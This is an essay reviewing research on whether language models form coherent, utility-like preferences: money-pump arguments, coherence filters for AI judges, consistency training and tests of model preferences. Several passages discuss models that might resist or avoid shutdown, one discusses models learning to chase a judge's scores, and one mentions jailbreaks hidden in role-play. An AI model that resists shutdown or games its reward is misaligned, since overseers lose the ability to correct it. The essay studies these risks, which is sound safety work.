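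The agreement can be unfair if one kind of offer is more common. With 25 mushroom evenings and 100 anchovy evenings, giving up both vetoes would lower David's total from 325 to 275. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by having the pair draw lots when they sign the contract. If John gives up his veto for certain and David gives up his with probability 1/4, the expected number of anchovy evenings stays at 100, and on average 25 evenings shift from mushroom to pepperoni. David's expected total rises from 325 to 350, and John's from 150 to 175. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that preferences with this kind of gap are unstable, because the agent always has an incentive to complete them.

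Their argument depends on the veto rule, under which the pair accepts a pizza only if it is an immediate improvement. Thornley had already pointed out a problem with that rule. If someone offers to swap A for B and then B for an improved version of A, an agent that follows the rule refuses the first swap and misses the improvement. An agent that looks ahead can accept both swaps without needing to form a preference between A and B first.

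*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) develops this reply into a general rule for choosing between plans, called Dynamic Strong Maximality. The agent may pick any plan it now finds acceptable, unless another of those plans dominated it earlier. Petersen proves that an agent following the rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty, and never has to choose against its preferences.

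The rule adapts one from *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley 2015), which argues that rational preferences need not be complete or transitive and need only be Suzumura consistent. This means that no chain of weak preferences leads back to its start if any link is strict. The condition is stronger than having no cycles of strict preference. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between A and C violates it, and the $1 pump above exploits that agent. The agent would satisfy the condition if it had a gap between A and C instead of being indifferent.

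In the pizza example, Petersen's rule excludes only the plan of keeping both vetoes, because it is the only dominated plan. The pair can lack any preference between the other three, but each of these plans matches a complete ranking of the toppings. For instance, if only John gives up his veto, the pair acts as though it ranked anchovy first, pepperoni second and mushroom third. More generally, when agents can also choose between plans at random, every undominated plan maximizes some weighted average of the members' utilities.

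A commenter on Petersen's post similarly objected that the rule just moves the completion of preferences to the start, because the agent picks a plan arbitrarily and then behaves as if its preferences were complete. Petersen distinguishes between what an agent's preferences permit and what it happens to do. Once a mule that can't compare hay with water sets off toward the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but its preferences also permitted choosing the water at the start.

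Petersen also considers agents that discover options they had not foreseen. These agents need to avoid options worse than those they have already turned down, which can close some gaps in their preferences, but not all. If any two Bangkok trips are comparable, and any two weeks at home are comparable, but no trip is comparable with any week at home, then the choice between the best trip and the best week at home stays arbitrary no matter how many decisions the agent has faced.

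So an agent can avoid dominated strategies without having complete preferences. But avoiding them makes its behaviour within a single plan look more complete than its preferences are, and this effect grows as the plan covers more of the agent's life.

### How much does exploitability cost?

The premise that advanced AI will avoid exploitation is also doubtful. The benefit of immunity to money pumps depends on how likely anyone is to use one. An exploiter would have to know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them, and be able to offer the right trades. Someone who can do this can probably also use lies, threats or better information, which work on expected-utility maximizers too.

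Immunity to money pumps also has drawbacks. Maximizing expected utility over a detailed model of the world is computationally intractable, so a real system would have to simplify its model or settle for an approximation. Making a system immune also takes effort that developers could use to improve it at something else, such as spotting fraud. These drawbacks may sometimes outweigh the benefits. For example, company boards often decide by majority vote, which can lead to cyclic preferences, yet firms run this way survive in competitive markets.

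A weaker version of the argument survives these objections. If an inconsistency leads to worse outcomes in situations that an agent often meets, whoever improves the agent has a reason to remove it. This would push agents toward expected-utility maximization in those situations, perhaps only approximately, but would have little effect on choices that rarely come up.

### Which losses does training punish?

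*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) describes three main ways an agent, such as a language model, could become more consistent. The agent could notice that its preferences are inconsistent and reform them. The process that produces the agent, such as deliberate design or selection for success, could favour consistency. Or consistent agents could have a competitive advantage over inconsistent ones. Grace believes that these incentives are real, even though an observer can describe any behaviour as maximizing something. But their strength is unknown, and Grace notes that humans still make inconsistent choices in Allais's example after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution.

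A coherence filter could at most be an example of the second route, selection by the process that produces the agent. It gives the model no way to examine its own preferences, and it doesn't make models compete for resources. Even as a form of selection, it filters the judge's verdicts, not the models. Training selects against exploitable models only if being exploitable lowers their reward.

In the filter experiments, the model couldn't be money-pumped through a series of trades, because it had nothing to trade away. It wrote responses to a prompt, received scores for them, and went on to the next prompt. Suppose a model tends to favour A over B, B over C, and C over A on different prompts. It loses reward wherever it favours the lower-scoring response, but it loses no additional reward for forming a cycle.

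In long tasks where a model acts as an agent, by contrast, early choices affect what it has later. Grace describes an assistant that buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 a week for less than it could have had for $5. If the reward depends on the final membership and the bill, training will make this sequence less likely.

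Several changes to the assistant would prevent the loss equally well. It could come to value morning classes consistently, compare each offer with those it has already turned down, or stop after the first purchase. Only the first makes its preferences more like a utility function, but all three would earn the same reward.

Wentworth and Lorell give a reason training might close gaps in preferences anyway. They acknowledge that their committee members are oddly inconsistent, since they ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they sign a contract. They suggest that this makes sense if the planning comes from elsewhere, such as from a designer or the algorithm that trains the model. Training could then shape the preferences of a model that doesn't look ahead.

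How much this helps depends on the tasks. Suppose that in half of them, a model that picks B over A can later exchange it for an improved A, and in the other half, a model that picks A can later exchange it for an improved B. If the model doesn't look ahead and picks A with probability p, it misses an improvement in

$$0.5p + 0.5(1-p) = 0.5$$

of the tasks, whatever p is. Giving it a fixed preference for A or B doesn't help at all. If the first kind makes up 60 percent of the tasks, always picking B reduces the share of missed improvements to 40 percent. Learning to look ahead reduces it to zero in both cases, so when a model is able to learn foresight, outcome-based training rewards that more than it rewards closing the gap.

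Long tasks do put pressure on gaps in a simpler way, because developers usually score the result with a number. Suppose A scores 10 and A− scores 9. Any score for B is above 9 or below 10, so the reward ranks B above A− or below A. A model that follows the reward can't keep both of the traveller's gaps, even if nobody offers it a trade.

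## Does a consistent training signal make the trained model consistent?

Training could make three things consistent: the reward, the model's verdicts when it acts as a judge, and its choices about outcomes, such as whether a user recovers from an illness or whether the model stays switched on. Giving every response in a group a numerical reward is enough to put that group in a single order. The worry about utility maximizers concerns the model's choices about outcomes, but most of the relevant experiments measure its verdicts.

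*Revealed Rationality* (2026) similarly distinguishes between methods that generate reward signals and methods that enforce coherence on a model's own outputs. Topological Consensus Rewards generates reward signals, and its tests measured only the quality of the trained models' responses.

### Training a judge on filtered verdicts

*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu et al., 2025) tested whether a judge model contradicts itself less if it learns from filtered verdicts. A large model, Qwen2.5-Max, compared pairs of responses that 14 language models had written to questions from the AlpacaEval benchmark. It judged each pair twice, once in each order. If it picked the same response both times, that response won, and otherwise the pair counted as a tie. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then learned to imitate Qwen2.5-Max's verdicts.

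The ELSPR filter draws an arrow from each loser to the winner, and arrows in both directions for a tie. It then finds strongly connected components, which are sets of responses where every member can be reached from every other by following arrows. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, they form one component. Within each component, the filter ranks responses by their number of wins, counting a tie as a win for both sides. It drops every verdict that conflicts with this ranking, which left about 80 percent of the training data. In the cycle above, A, B and C have the same number of wins, so the filter treats them as tied and drops all the verdicts among them, whereas Topological Consensus Rewards has to pick an arbitrary order.

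Yu and colleagues then tested the judges on responses from seven other language models. They measured the share of responses that belonged to a component of three or more, leaving out components made up entirely of ties:

| Training of the judge | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 81.5% | 70.3% |
| Unfiltered verdicts | 64.3% | 60.6% |
| Filtered verdicts | 50.5% | 48.1% |

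Imitating the large model already made Qwen2.5-7B more consistent, and filtering the verdicts reduced the share by another 13.8 points. Qwen2.5-7B ended up more consistent than the large model, which scored 68.0 percent. Removing a random 20 percent of the verdicts had almost no effect, so having less data doesn't explain the improvement from filtering.

These percentages are much higher than the cycle rates of 5 to 9 percent for groups of four, partly because the groups are larger and partly because ties count. Suppose a judge prefers the Bangkok trip with breakfast to the one without, but when it compares either trip with the week at home, it picks whichever option comes first in the prompt. Both comparisons with home are then ties, as in the traveller's preferential gaps. You can follow arrows from any of the three options to any other, so all three count as non-transitive, although no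 strict preferences form a cycle. The filter gives home and the better trip two wins each and the worse trip one. It keeps the verdicts that rank the better trip above the worse one and the verdict that ranks home above the worse trip, and drops the other verdicts involving home. The filter therefore removes cycles, but it also turns the gap between home and the worse trip into a strict preference.

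Much of the improvement may come from fewer ties. When Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment with instructions that allowed the judge to declare a tie, the share fell only from 78.5 to 75.1 percent on average, and it rose on one of the five sets of questions. When the judge had to pick a winner, the share fell by about 13 points on the same sets. Filtering may have done more to teach the judge to give the same answer in both orders than to teach it a ranking.

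The gain carried over to new questions. Each judge trained on one of AlpacaEval's five sets. Filtering reduced the average share from 59.9 to 46.7 percent on the set the judge trained on, and from 65.4 to 51.5 percent on the other four. But all five sets contain general instructions for a chatbot, the same seven models wrote the test responses, and the judge's instructions stayed the same, so the experiment doesn't test whether the judge became more consistent about anything other than the quality of chatbot responses.

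Agreement with human judgments rose by only 0.6 points, from 66.5 to 67.1 percent. In the March 2026 version of the paper, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report an equally large fall in non-transitivity and add a check of the discarded verdicts. Human annotators agreed with each other on 34.4 percent of the discarded data and 52.6 percent of the remaining data. The judge agreed with people on 51.2 percent of the discarded data and 80.6 percent of the rest. So the filter does find comparisons on which the judge is unreliable. Annotators might disagree about these comparisons because the responses are nearly equal or because different annotators weigh different standards. Yu, Liu and colleagues name both as causes of non-transitive verdicts in the first version of the paper.

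Even after the judge trained on filtered verdicts, about half of the responses still belonged to a non-transitive component. This kind of judge reads two responses together and outputs a verdict, and its design doesn't require it to score each response separately and compare the scores. A reward model that scores responses one at a time can't produce a cycle, whatever data it trains on, but a pairwise judge has to learn consistency from examples and may fail on responses that differ from them.

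### Repairing the rankings

In the earlier paper *Aligning with Logic*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) repaired the training data instead of only removing parts of it. They started with human comparisons of text summaries and flipped 10 percent of the labels at random to simulate noise. Their method, REPAIR, gives each summary a score equal to its wins minus its losses, divided by its number of comparisons. It then ranks the summaries by score and generates the comparisons that the ranking implies, including ones that no person had made. The resulting data had 30,900 comparisons, up from 14,800, and no contradictions.

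They trained Llama-3-8B on each version of the data and measured how often its preferences among five random summaries contained no cycle, and how often its verdict stayed the same when the summaries swapped places. They also measured how often its answers to "which is better?" and "which is worse?" were opposites, and how often it agreed with people.

| Training data | No cycle | Same in both orders | "Worse" fits "better" | Agrees with people |
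|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 70.2% | 63.8% | 64.3% |
| Noisy | 91.9% | 88.4% | 61.0% | 70.3% |
| Repaired | 95.4% | 91.2% | 60.8% | 70.1% |
| Repaired, with "worse" questions | 95.2% | 90.5% | 87.9% | 69.7% |

Training on noisy data accounts for most of the improvement in the first column. Only 87.6 percent of groups in the noisy data were free of cycles, so the trained model was more consistent than its training data. This is probably because the text of a summary doesn't predict which labels someone has flipped at random. A model that learns general patterns will mostly ignore such errors, so filtering them out helps less. But a model can learn conflicts between standards, because they depend on the content of the responses.

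Repairing the data raised the figure by another 3.5 points. That is about the difference between two measurements of the untrained model, which scored 81.1 percent in this experiment and 84.7 percent in another. But the repaired data also gave better results when the team matched the amount of data (96.3 versus 92.4 percent) and on a separate task of ranking documents (91.3 versus 86.7 percent), so the benefit is probably real, though small. With matched amounts of data, repairing it lowered agreement with people from 71.3 to 69.1 percent.

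The third column is the most relevant to whether the model acquired a preference. A model that prefers summary A to summary B should call B the worse one. After training on a contradiction-free ranking, the model's answers about which summary was better and which was worse were consistent only 60.8 percent of the time, when chance would give 50 percent. The figure rose to 87.9 percent only after training included questions about which summary was worse. The model had learned to answer one question consistently, but this didn't carry over to the reverse question. We should therefore be cautious about assuming that consistency in judging text will spread to choices about money, shutdown or anything else outside training.

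### Consistency as a training goal

Other methods train for consistency directly, but "consistency" means different things in different methods. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) trains models to ignore irrelevant parts of a prompt, such as a user's suggestion of a wrong answer or a role-playing story that hides a harmful request. One version has the model answer the plain request, then trains it to give the same answer when the extra text is present. Another trains the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading, to match those for the plain request.

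The team measured how often models resisted a user's wrong suggestion, how often disguised harmful requests succeeded, and whether the models still answered harmless requests. On one benchmark, training Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers reduced the success rate of disguised harmful requests from 67.8 to 2.9 percent. It also made the model refuse more harmless requests that looked dangerous. The team didn't test whether the models' preferences were transitive. A model could give the same answers however anyone phrased the questions and still choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

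Irpan and colleagues also compared how the two versions affected the internal activations of a smaller model, Gemma 3 4B. Training on answers made the model's behaviour on plain and disguised prompts more similar, but made its activations less similar. The researchers also warn that the method could make a model consistently unsafe if its answers to plain requests were bad to begin with.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used consistency to create training labels without human judgments. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, searches for a set of labels D with a high score on

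$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)) - I(D).$$

The sum measures how well a pretrained model can predict each label $y_i$ from all the others. I(D) counts contradictions between pairs of labels, and α sets the balance between the sum and I(D). For comparisons between responses, I(D) counts a contradiction only when the labels say both that A is better than B and that B is better than A, so the labels could still contain a three-way cycle.

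On comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness, a model trained on these labels agreed with reference labels 68.0 percent of the time, compared with 65.5 percent for one trained on human labels. Removing the check for contradictions almost always ruined the labels for this task, because the search gave every comparison the same label, which made the labels easy to predict. On a test of common misconceptions, removing the check made the results only moderately worse. Wen and colleagues attribute their success mainly to the sum, which measures how well a model can predict each label from the others. They also found that their labels worked better than equally accurate labels with random errors. This supports the idea that models learn more readily from labels that fit together. Here, labels fit together if a model can predict them from each other, whether or not they form a ranking.

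They also trained a reward model on 5,000 comparisons labelled this way and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. A separate reward model scored this assistant's responses about as highly on average as those of an assistant trained with human labels. As in the filter experiments, this score measures the quality of the responses, not the assistant's preferences.

### Choices about outcomes

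No one appears to have published an experiment that trains one model on filtered rewards and another on unfiltered rewards, then compares how well a utility function fits each model's choices. Such a test would have to include gambles and choices unrelated to the training prompts. It would also need to detect small differences, because existing models already do well on simple versions. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), utilities fitted to seven models' choices predicted 94.4 percent of further choices on average.

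The closest experiment trains models to maximize expected utility directly. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, gave small models cases from 20 datasets in areas such as medicine, finance and education. In one case, a model has to decide whether to offer academic support to a student who might drop out. If unnecessary support costs $c_1$ and failing to prevent a dropout costs $c_2$, then offering support has the lower expected cost when the probability of dropping out is at least

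$$p^* = \frac{c_1}{c_1 + c_2}.$$

With costs of 100 and 1,000, the model should offer support if the probability is above about 9 percent.

Before training, the small models often acted against the probabilities they had just stated, and changed those probabilities when the prompt mentioned costs. Yamin and colleagues first asked each model for a probability without mentioning costs, then trained it to keep that probability and take the action with the lower expected cost. To check whether the models had learned more than a format, they left whole subject areas and ways of describing the costs, such as insurance or betting, out of training. Training made the models substantially more coherent, and in many situations the improvement carried over to the unseen subjects and descriptions.

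So a model can learn the procedure of maximizing expected utility, and the skill can generalize. But the researchers taught it by computing the right action for every training example, which a coherence filter does not do. The prompts also supplied the costs, so the model learned to apply someone else's utilities and didn't need any of its own. In a further experiment, the researchers removed one or both costs from the prompts and trained models to say what was missing instead of choosing. These models became worse at decisions where all the information was present. For five of the six models, the best overall results came from using two separately trained copies, one to check for missing costs and one to decide.

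*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar exercise in which researchers trained two models toward a chosen utility function over investment portfolios. The training target was

$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \kappa\,[U(A) - U(B)],$$

where κ sets how strongly a difference in utility affects the choice. The researchers added separate terms to prevent the models from favouring whichever portfolio came first, or changing their odds between A and B when an obviously worse third option appeared. Even with an explicit utility function as the target, they didn't rely on the rest of a rational chooser's behaviour to follow automatically.

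### Reward and the learned goal

There is one precise sense in which training does pass the structure of a reward to the model. Suppose the reward r is fixed and training includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the original model. The best policy is then

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. The implied reward in direct preference optimization comes from rearranging this formula, and it differs from r(x, y) only by β log Z(x), which is the same for every response to x. Anyone who knows the probabilities before and after training can therefore recover how far apart the rewards of any two responses to a prompt are. If β is 1 and A scores 2 points more than a response B that was originally just as likely, A ends up about 7.4 times as likely as B.

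These probabilities describe what the model writes in answer to x, which still isn't a preference about outcomes. Asking the same model whether A or B is better is a different prompt with its own probabilities, and training may never have rewarded an answer to it. Z(x) also differs from prompt to prompt, so we can't use the probabilities alone to weigh a better answer to one question against a worse answer to another.

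Alexander Turner, who later worked with Irpan on consistency training, made a broader argument in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. Reward determines how training updates the model, but the model need not represent the reward or try to increase it. Turner concluded that a trained model probably won't value reward for its own sake. Its values, if it has any, depend on which internal processes produced the rewarded behaviour and became stronger as a result.

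For example, suppose training rewards a model for correct answers about medicine doses. The model might learn to care about patients, to imitate a careful pharmacist, or to produce whatever a judge would score highly. If all three lead to the same answers, they earn the same reward, so a reward that follows a consistent ranking doesn't favour any of them. A model that imitates a pharmacist might also imitate a pharmacist's inconsistencies outside work.

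One reply is that the three don't always lead to the same answers. If the judge favours longer responses, a model that aims for high scores will write longer ones, while a model whose only goal is patients' welfare will not. Training then favours aiming for the score, at least in a model with enough information about how training works. Such a model could have a single goal that applies to every task. But the filter doesn't produce that goal. It leaves biases like this one in place, and any reward with exploitable errors would create the same pressure.

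Another reply is that the model's internal goal matters less as training becomes more varied. A model that earns high reward across millions of different tasks has to behave much like a reward maximizer on all of them, whatever its goal. This is a good argument about behaviour on tasks like those in training, but a weaker one about situations that training seldom covers, such as a real opportunity to avoid shutdown. Models with different goals could act differently there even if they had received the same rewards throughout training.

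### Does simplicity favour a single goal?

Even if reward doesn't specify a goal, training might tend to produce a unified one because one goal is simpler than a long list of habits. In a 2023 essay, AI researcher Richard Ngo describes a related process called value systematization, in which an agent can come to treat its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader value. For example, someone who starts with separate rules against lying, stealing and hurting people might become a utilitarian, who sees all of these rules as ways to increase wellbeing and gives up a rule when it conflicts with that aim.

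We can put the argument in terms of description length. Suppose a model needs n separate habits, each of which takes a bits to describe. A single goal takes g bits, and the ability to work out how to achieve it takes another m. The single goal is the shorter description when

$$na > g + m.$$

As training covers more situations, n grows. If planning is also useful for other reasons, the model may already be able to do it, and then the single goal adds only g bits to the description. If training favours short descriptions, it could eventually favour a single goal in a general-purpose model.

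A coherence filter could help a model learn a single goal if contradictory rewards would otherwise make it learn exceptions to that goal. But the results with flipped labels suggest that random errors mostly have little effect on what models learn, so removing them would help little. Systematic exceptions interfere more with learning a single goal, and the filter can add some of its own. For example, if it resolves one preference cycle in favour of accuracy and the next in favour of brevity, no simple goal explains both choices.

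Simplicity also depends on what the model has already learned. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) analyses methods such as the one Wen and colleagues used, and measures description length relative to a pretrained model, so something is simple if the pretrained model assigns it a high probability. For example, Wen and colleagues built a set of poem comparisons in which the poem that mentioned the sun was always the better one. A programmer could write that rule in one line, but their method did no better than chance at finding it, because the rule isn't part of what a language model has learned about good poetry.

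For a model trained on human writing, then, the simplest account of its rewards may be a familiar concept such as "a helpful assistant". That concept is unified in some ways, but it includes many standards, with no fixed way to trade them off against each other. The case for value systematization is stronger for models that spend long periods reasoning about their own values, since they could notice conflicts and resolve them. Neither the two kinds of consistency training described above nor the filter experiments test whether this happens.

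### A numerical reward that trains for gaps

A scalar reward can also push a model away from complete preferences. Thornley, whose argument about completeness relied on agents that keep their preferential gaps, has proposed training agents to lack preferences between earlier and later shutdown. Such an agent would prefer one history to another only if both have the same length. It should then have no reason to give anything up to delay its own shutdown.

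*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes work by Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained agents of this kind with a reward called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Histories). The agents moved around small grids collecting coins, and could extend the game by stepping on a button. The researchers measured usefulness and neutrality. Usefulness is how well an agent collects coins, compared with the best possible result for a game of the same length. Neutrality is highest when the agent is equally likely to choose each available length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both.

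A simplified example shows how such a reward works. An agent plays two games and doesn't remember the first when it plays the second. In each game, it chooses a short or a long version and earns the share of that version's coins that it collects. If it chooses the same length twice, the second reward is halved. An agent that always collects every coin and chooses the short version with probability p has an expected total of

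$$2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[p^2 + (1-p)^2\right].$$

The total is 1.5 if the agent always makes the same choice, and it reaches its maximum of 1.75 when p is one half. Suppose we add a coin to the long version. The agent still earns a full reward for collecting all the coins in either version, so one half is still best. But within the long version, leaving a coin behind lowers its reward. The agent therefore prefers more coins to fewer when the length is the same, but an extra coin doesn't change its choice between lengths. This pattern distinguishes a preferential gap from indifference.

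This would not work with a fixed score for each result. If the short version is always worth s and the long version l, an agent that chooses the short version with probability p has an expected reward of ps + (1 − p)l per game. This is linear in p, so the best policy is to choose the higher-scoring length every time. If the scores are equal, any p is optimal, but a single extra coin breaks the tie. The DReST reward avoids the problem because the value of choosing a length depends on how often the agent has chosen it before.

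A critic could object that the agent still has complete preferences, only over series of games instead of single games. On this view, the agent behaves as though it were maximizing its expected total reward, and it randomizes because that raises the total. The objection is correct about the reward, which gives every series a number, but whether it is correct about the agent depends on what the agent has learned. If the agent just chooses a length at random in each game, it has no preference between lengths that could motivate it to resist shutdown. If it is trying to maximize the total for the series, it might stop randomizing when it realizes that no more games will follow. Both agents would score equally well on Neutrality during training.

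## How consistent are the preferences of current models?

Without an experiment that compares filtered with unfiltered training, the best evidence comes from tests of existing models, which show how close ordinary training brings a model to having a utility function. The results seem to conflict. By one measure, the largest models almost never express contradictory preferences, but by another, even the most consistent model does so about a fifth of the time.

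### A utility function for 500 outcomes

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest claim of consistency. The team compiled 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed pairs of these to 23 language models and asked which state of the world the model would prefer, allowing only the answers A and B. They repeated the questions in both orders and pooled the answers to estimate how often a model chooses one outcome over another. There are 124,750 possible pairs, so they used an algorithm to pick the most informative ones.

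They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a random utility model in which each outcome's utility varies from draw to draw along a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The draws for different outcomes are independent, so

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi(d/s), \qquad d = \mu_x - \mu_y, \qquad s = \sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2},$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both variances are 1/2, the model chooses x about 84 percent of the time. With variances of 2, it chooses x about 69 percent of the time.

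Larger models were more decisive, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices more accurately. In the largest models, the chance of finding a cycle among three randomly chosen outcomes was below 1 percent, compared with 25 percent if choices were made by coin flip.

Mazeika and colleagues treat decisiveness as a sign of complete preferences. But a forced choice can't show whether a preference is complete, because a model with a preferential gap still has to answer A or B. To detect a gap, we would have to improve one option slightly and see whether the choices change, as with the free breakfast.

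The team also tested gambles. Some had stated odds, such as a 50 percent chance of $100 and otherwise nothing. For others, such as a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028, the model had to judge the odds itself. The researchers estimated each gamble's utility from the model's choices, as they did for any other outcome, and compared it with the average utility of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. For the election, the possible results were victories by individual candidates. The average difference between the two values was smaller in models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

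This is a more demanding test than looking for cycles because it checks whether the numbers work as expected utilities, not just as a ranking. However, preferences can violate independence even when the average error is small. In Allais's example, the first choice is between a certain $2,400 and a gamble worth $2,409 on average, and the second is between gambles worth $816 and $825. Someone who maximizes average winnings but undervalues the $2,409 gamble by $10, or 0.4 percent of the top prize, will take the certain $2,400 and then the $825 gamble, a pair of choices that no expected-utility function fits.

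### Why a good fit is weak evidence

A chooser with crude preferences could also do well on a test with 500 varied outcomes. Suppose it can only sort outcomes into five equally large levels, from terrible to wonderful. Within a level, it settles each pair with a coin flip and sticks to the result. Three random outcomes all fall into the same level about 4 percent of the time, and a quarter of those trios form a cycle, so the cycle rate is about 1 percent. A utility function with five values would predict every choice between levels and half the choices within them, or 90 percent in total. With ten levels, the cycle rate would be 0.25 percent and the accuracy 95 percent.

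A low cycle rate rules out random choice, but it doesn't show that a model has a precise value for each outcome. A model could learn a rough ranking from text written by people, who mostly agree about which events are good and which are bad.

Pooling the two orders can also hide a contradiction. A model that always picks the first option chooses x when x comes first and y when y comes first. Its pooled choice rate is 50 percent for each, so it appears indifferent.

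A third limitation is that the researchers fitted and tested the utilities on the same list of outcomes. If the utilities describe what a model values, they should also constrain its choices when someone changes an outcome. A traveller who prefers a week in Bangkok to a week at home should still prefer Bangkok if the hotel adds a free breakfast.

### Improving one option step by step

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this kind of consistency on outcomes from the same list. For each outcome, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse versions and three better ones by changing a single property, which made a seven-step ladder with the original in the middle. The team kept 100 ladders after several checks. In one check, GPT-5.5 had to recover the intended order after seeing all seven versions shuffled.

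Each version then competed with 30 fixed comparison statements. For every pair, a model made 20 choices, half with the options in one order and half in the other. This gave 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model chose the seven versions over one comparison statement. A curve passed the main test, called strict monotonicity, if the win rate never fell from one step to the next:

$$p_1 \leq p_2 \leq \dots \leq p_7.$$

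Across 16 configurations, each a model with reasoning on or off, an average of 59.5 percent of curves passed, with a range of 10.1 to 80.1 percent. Confusion about which versions were better doesn't explain the failures, because models comparing two versions from the same ladder directly chose the better one 97.3 percent of the time on average.

The table shows the six models the team tested both ways. The trend columns give the share of curves with a statistically significant rise from the worst version to the best.

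| Model | Passed, reasoning off | Passed, reasoning on | Trend, reasoning off | Trend, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

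Consistency didn't rise steadily with size. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the full GPT-5.4 in both modes, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, passed about as often as GPT-5.4 did with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, might make the small model more coherent, but they didn't test this. Reasoning raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models by 17 to 33 points, but it raised Nemotron's and Opus's only slightly and lowered GLM-4.5's.

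### What the ladder score measures

A curve fails if the win rate falls at any of its six steps. If each step had an independent 8 percent chance of a fall, about 61 percent of curves would pass, close to the average in the experiment. A curve can also fail without a cycle in the model's preferences. If a model chooses one version over the comparison statement 95 percent of the time and the next, better version 90 percent of the time, the curve fails, even though the model usually prefers both versions. A cycle in its majority choices would require the win rate to drop from above 50 percent to below it.

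Ajayi and colleagues got a more favourable result from a weaker test. They used part of the data to predict the rest and found that taking account of a version's place on its ladder improved the predictions for 95.1 percent of ladders. Models therefore tended to respond to improvements in the right direction, but not reliably at every step.

Flat curves pass the strict test, and often they should. If a comparison statement is far better than anything on the ladder, a coherent model will choose it every time, but the resulting flat curve gives no evidence that the model detects the improvements along the ladder. A curve that stays at 50 percent also passes, and it could come from a model that always picks the first option. It could also come from a preferential gap, which means that a model with incomplete preferences could pass.

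Opus 4.6's average curves were notably flat, which may explain part of its lead. With reasoning on, 80.1 percent of its curves passed but only 58.0 percent had a significant upward trend, so at least 22 percent passed without one. Reasoning also reduced the share of curves with a significant trend in all six models, so some of the gains in the GPT-5.4 family may come from flatter curves.

The base version of GLM-4.5, which has only learned to predict text, had the lowest score, 10.1 percent. The post-trained version scored 79.5 percent with reasoning off. Post-training, which includes training on preferences, may have made the model more coherent, but part of the gap could come from how the researchers measured the two versions. They sampled answers from the post-trained model at temperature 0, where a model almost always gives its most likely answer. For the base model, they used the probabilities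 of the two answers. If the probability of choosing a ladder version falls from 31 to 30 percent, the base model's curve fails. At temperature 0, a model with the same probabilities would choose the comparison statement both times, so its curve would stay flat and pass.

The paper also gives conflicting accounts of the base model's behaviour. An appendix describes the model's trend as strong but in the wrong direction, while the main results report a significant upward trend in 87.4 percent of its curves. We therefore can't use the comparison to determine how much post-training changed the model's preferences.

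Ajayi and colleagues found the fewest passing curves on personal freedom and religion and the most on life and species. They argue that generic noise would affect every subject equally, so the failures may reflect disagreements in the models' training text. That is plausible, but the experiment had only three ladders about personal freedom and one about religion.

### Moral choices and the effect of averaging

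The outcomes in the first two experiments often differ greatly in value. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) used options that were closer in value. These were one-sentence descriptions of people violating seven moral principles from psychology, including fairness, loyalty and care for others' physical wellbeing. The model had to choose the morally worse act in pairs such as a boy setting traps to kill stray cats and a US ambassador joking in Britain about the stupidity of Americans.

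The researchers grouped the descriptions into six blocks of roughly similar severity and presented every pair in both orders. This gave 12 sets of choices per model, each covering all 21 pairs of principles. They tested five models with reasoning off and, instead of sampling answers, read the probabilities that the model gave to each answer. They then checked every set against three standards:

| Standard | Requirement | Sets that met it |
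|---|---|---|
| One ranking, weakly | The model favours the higher-ranked principle in every pair with probability at least 1/2 | 36 of 60 (60%) |
| One ranking, decisively | The same, with probability at least 9/10 | 8 of 60 (13%) |
| A mixture of rankings | The probabilities match random draws from some collection of rankings | 13 of 60 (22%) |

The first result is far better than chance, since only 0.24 percent of sets would fit a ranking if coin flips decided all 21 pairs. But few models applied their ranking decisively, and six of the eight sets that met the stricter standard came from GPT-5.2.

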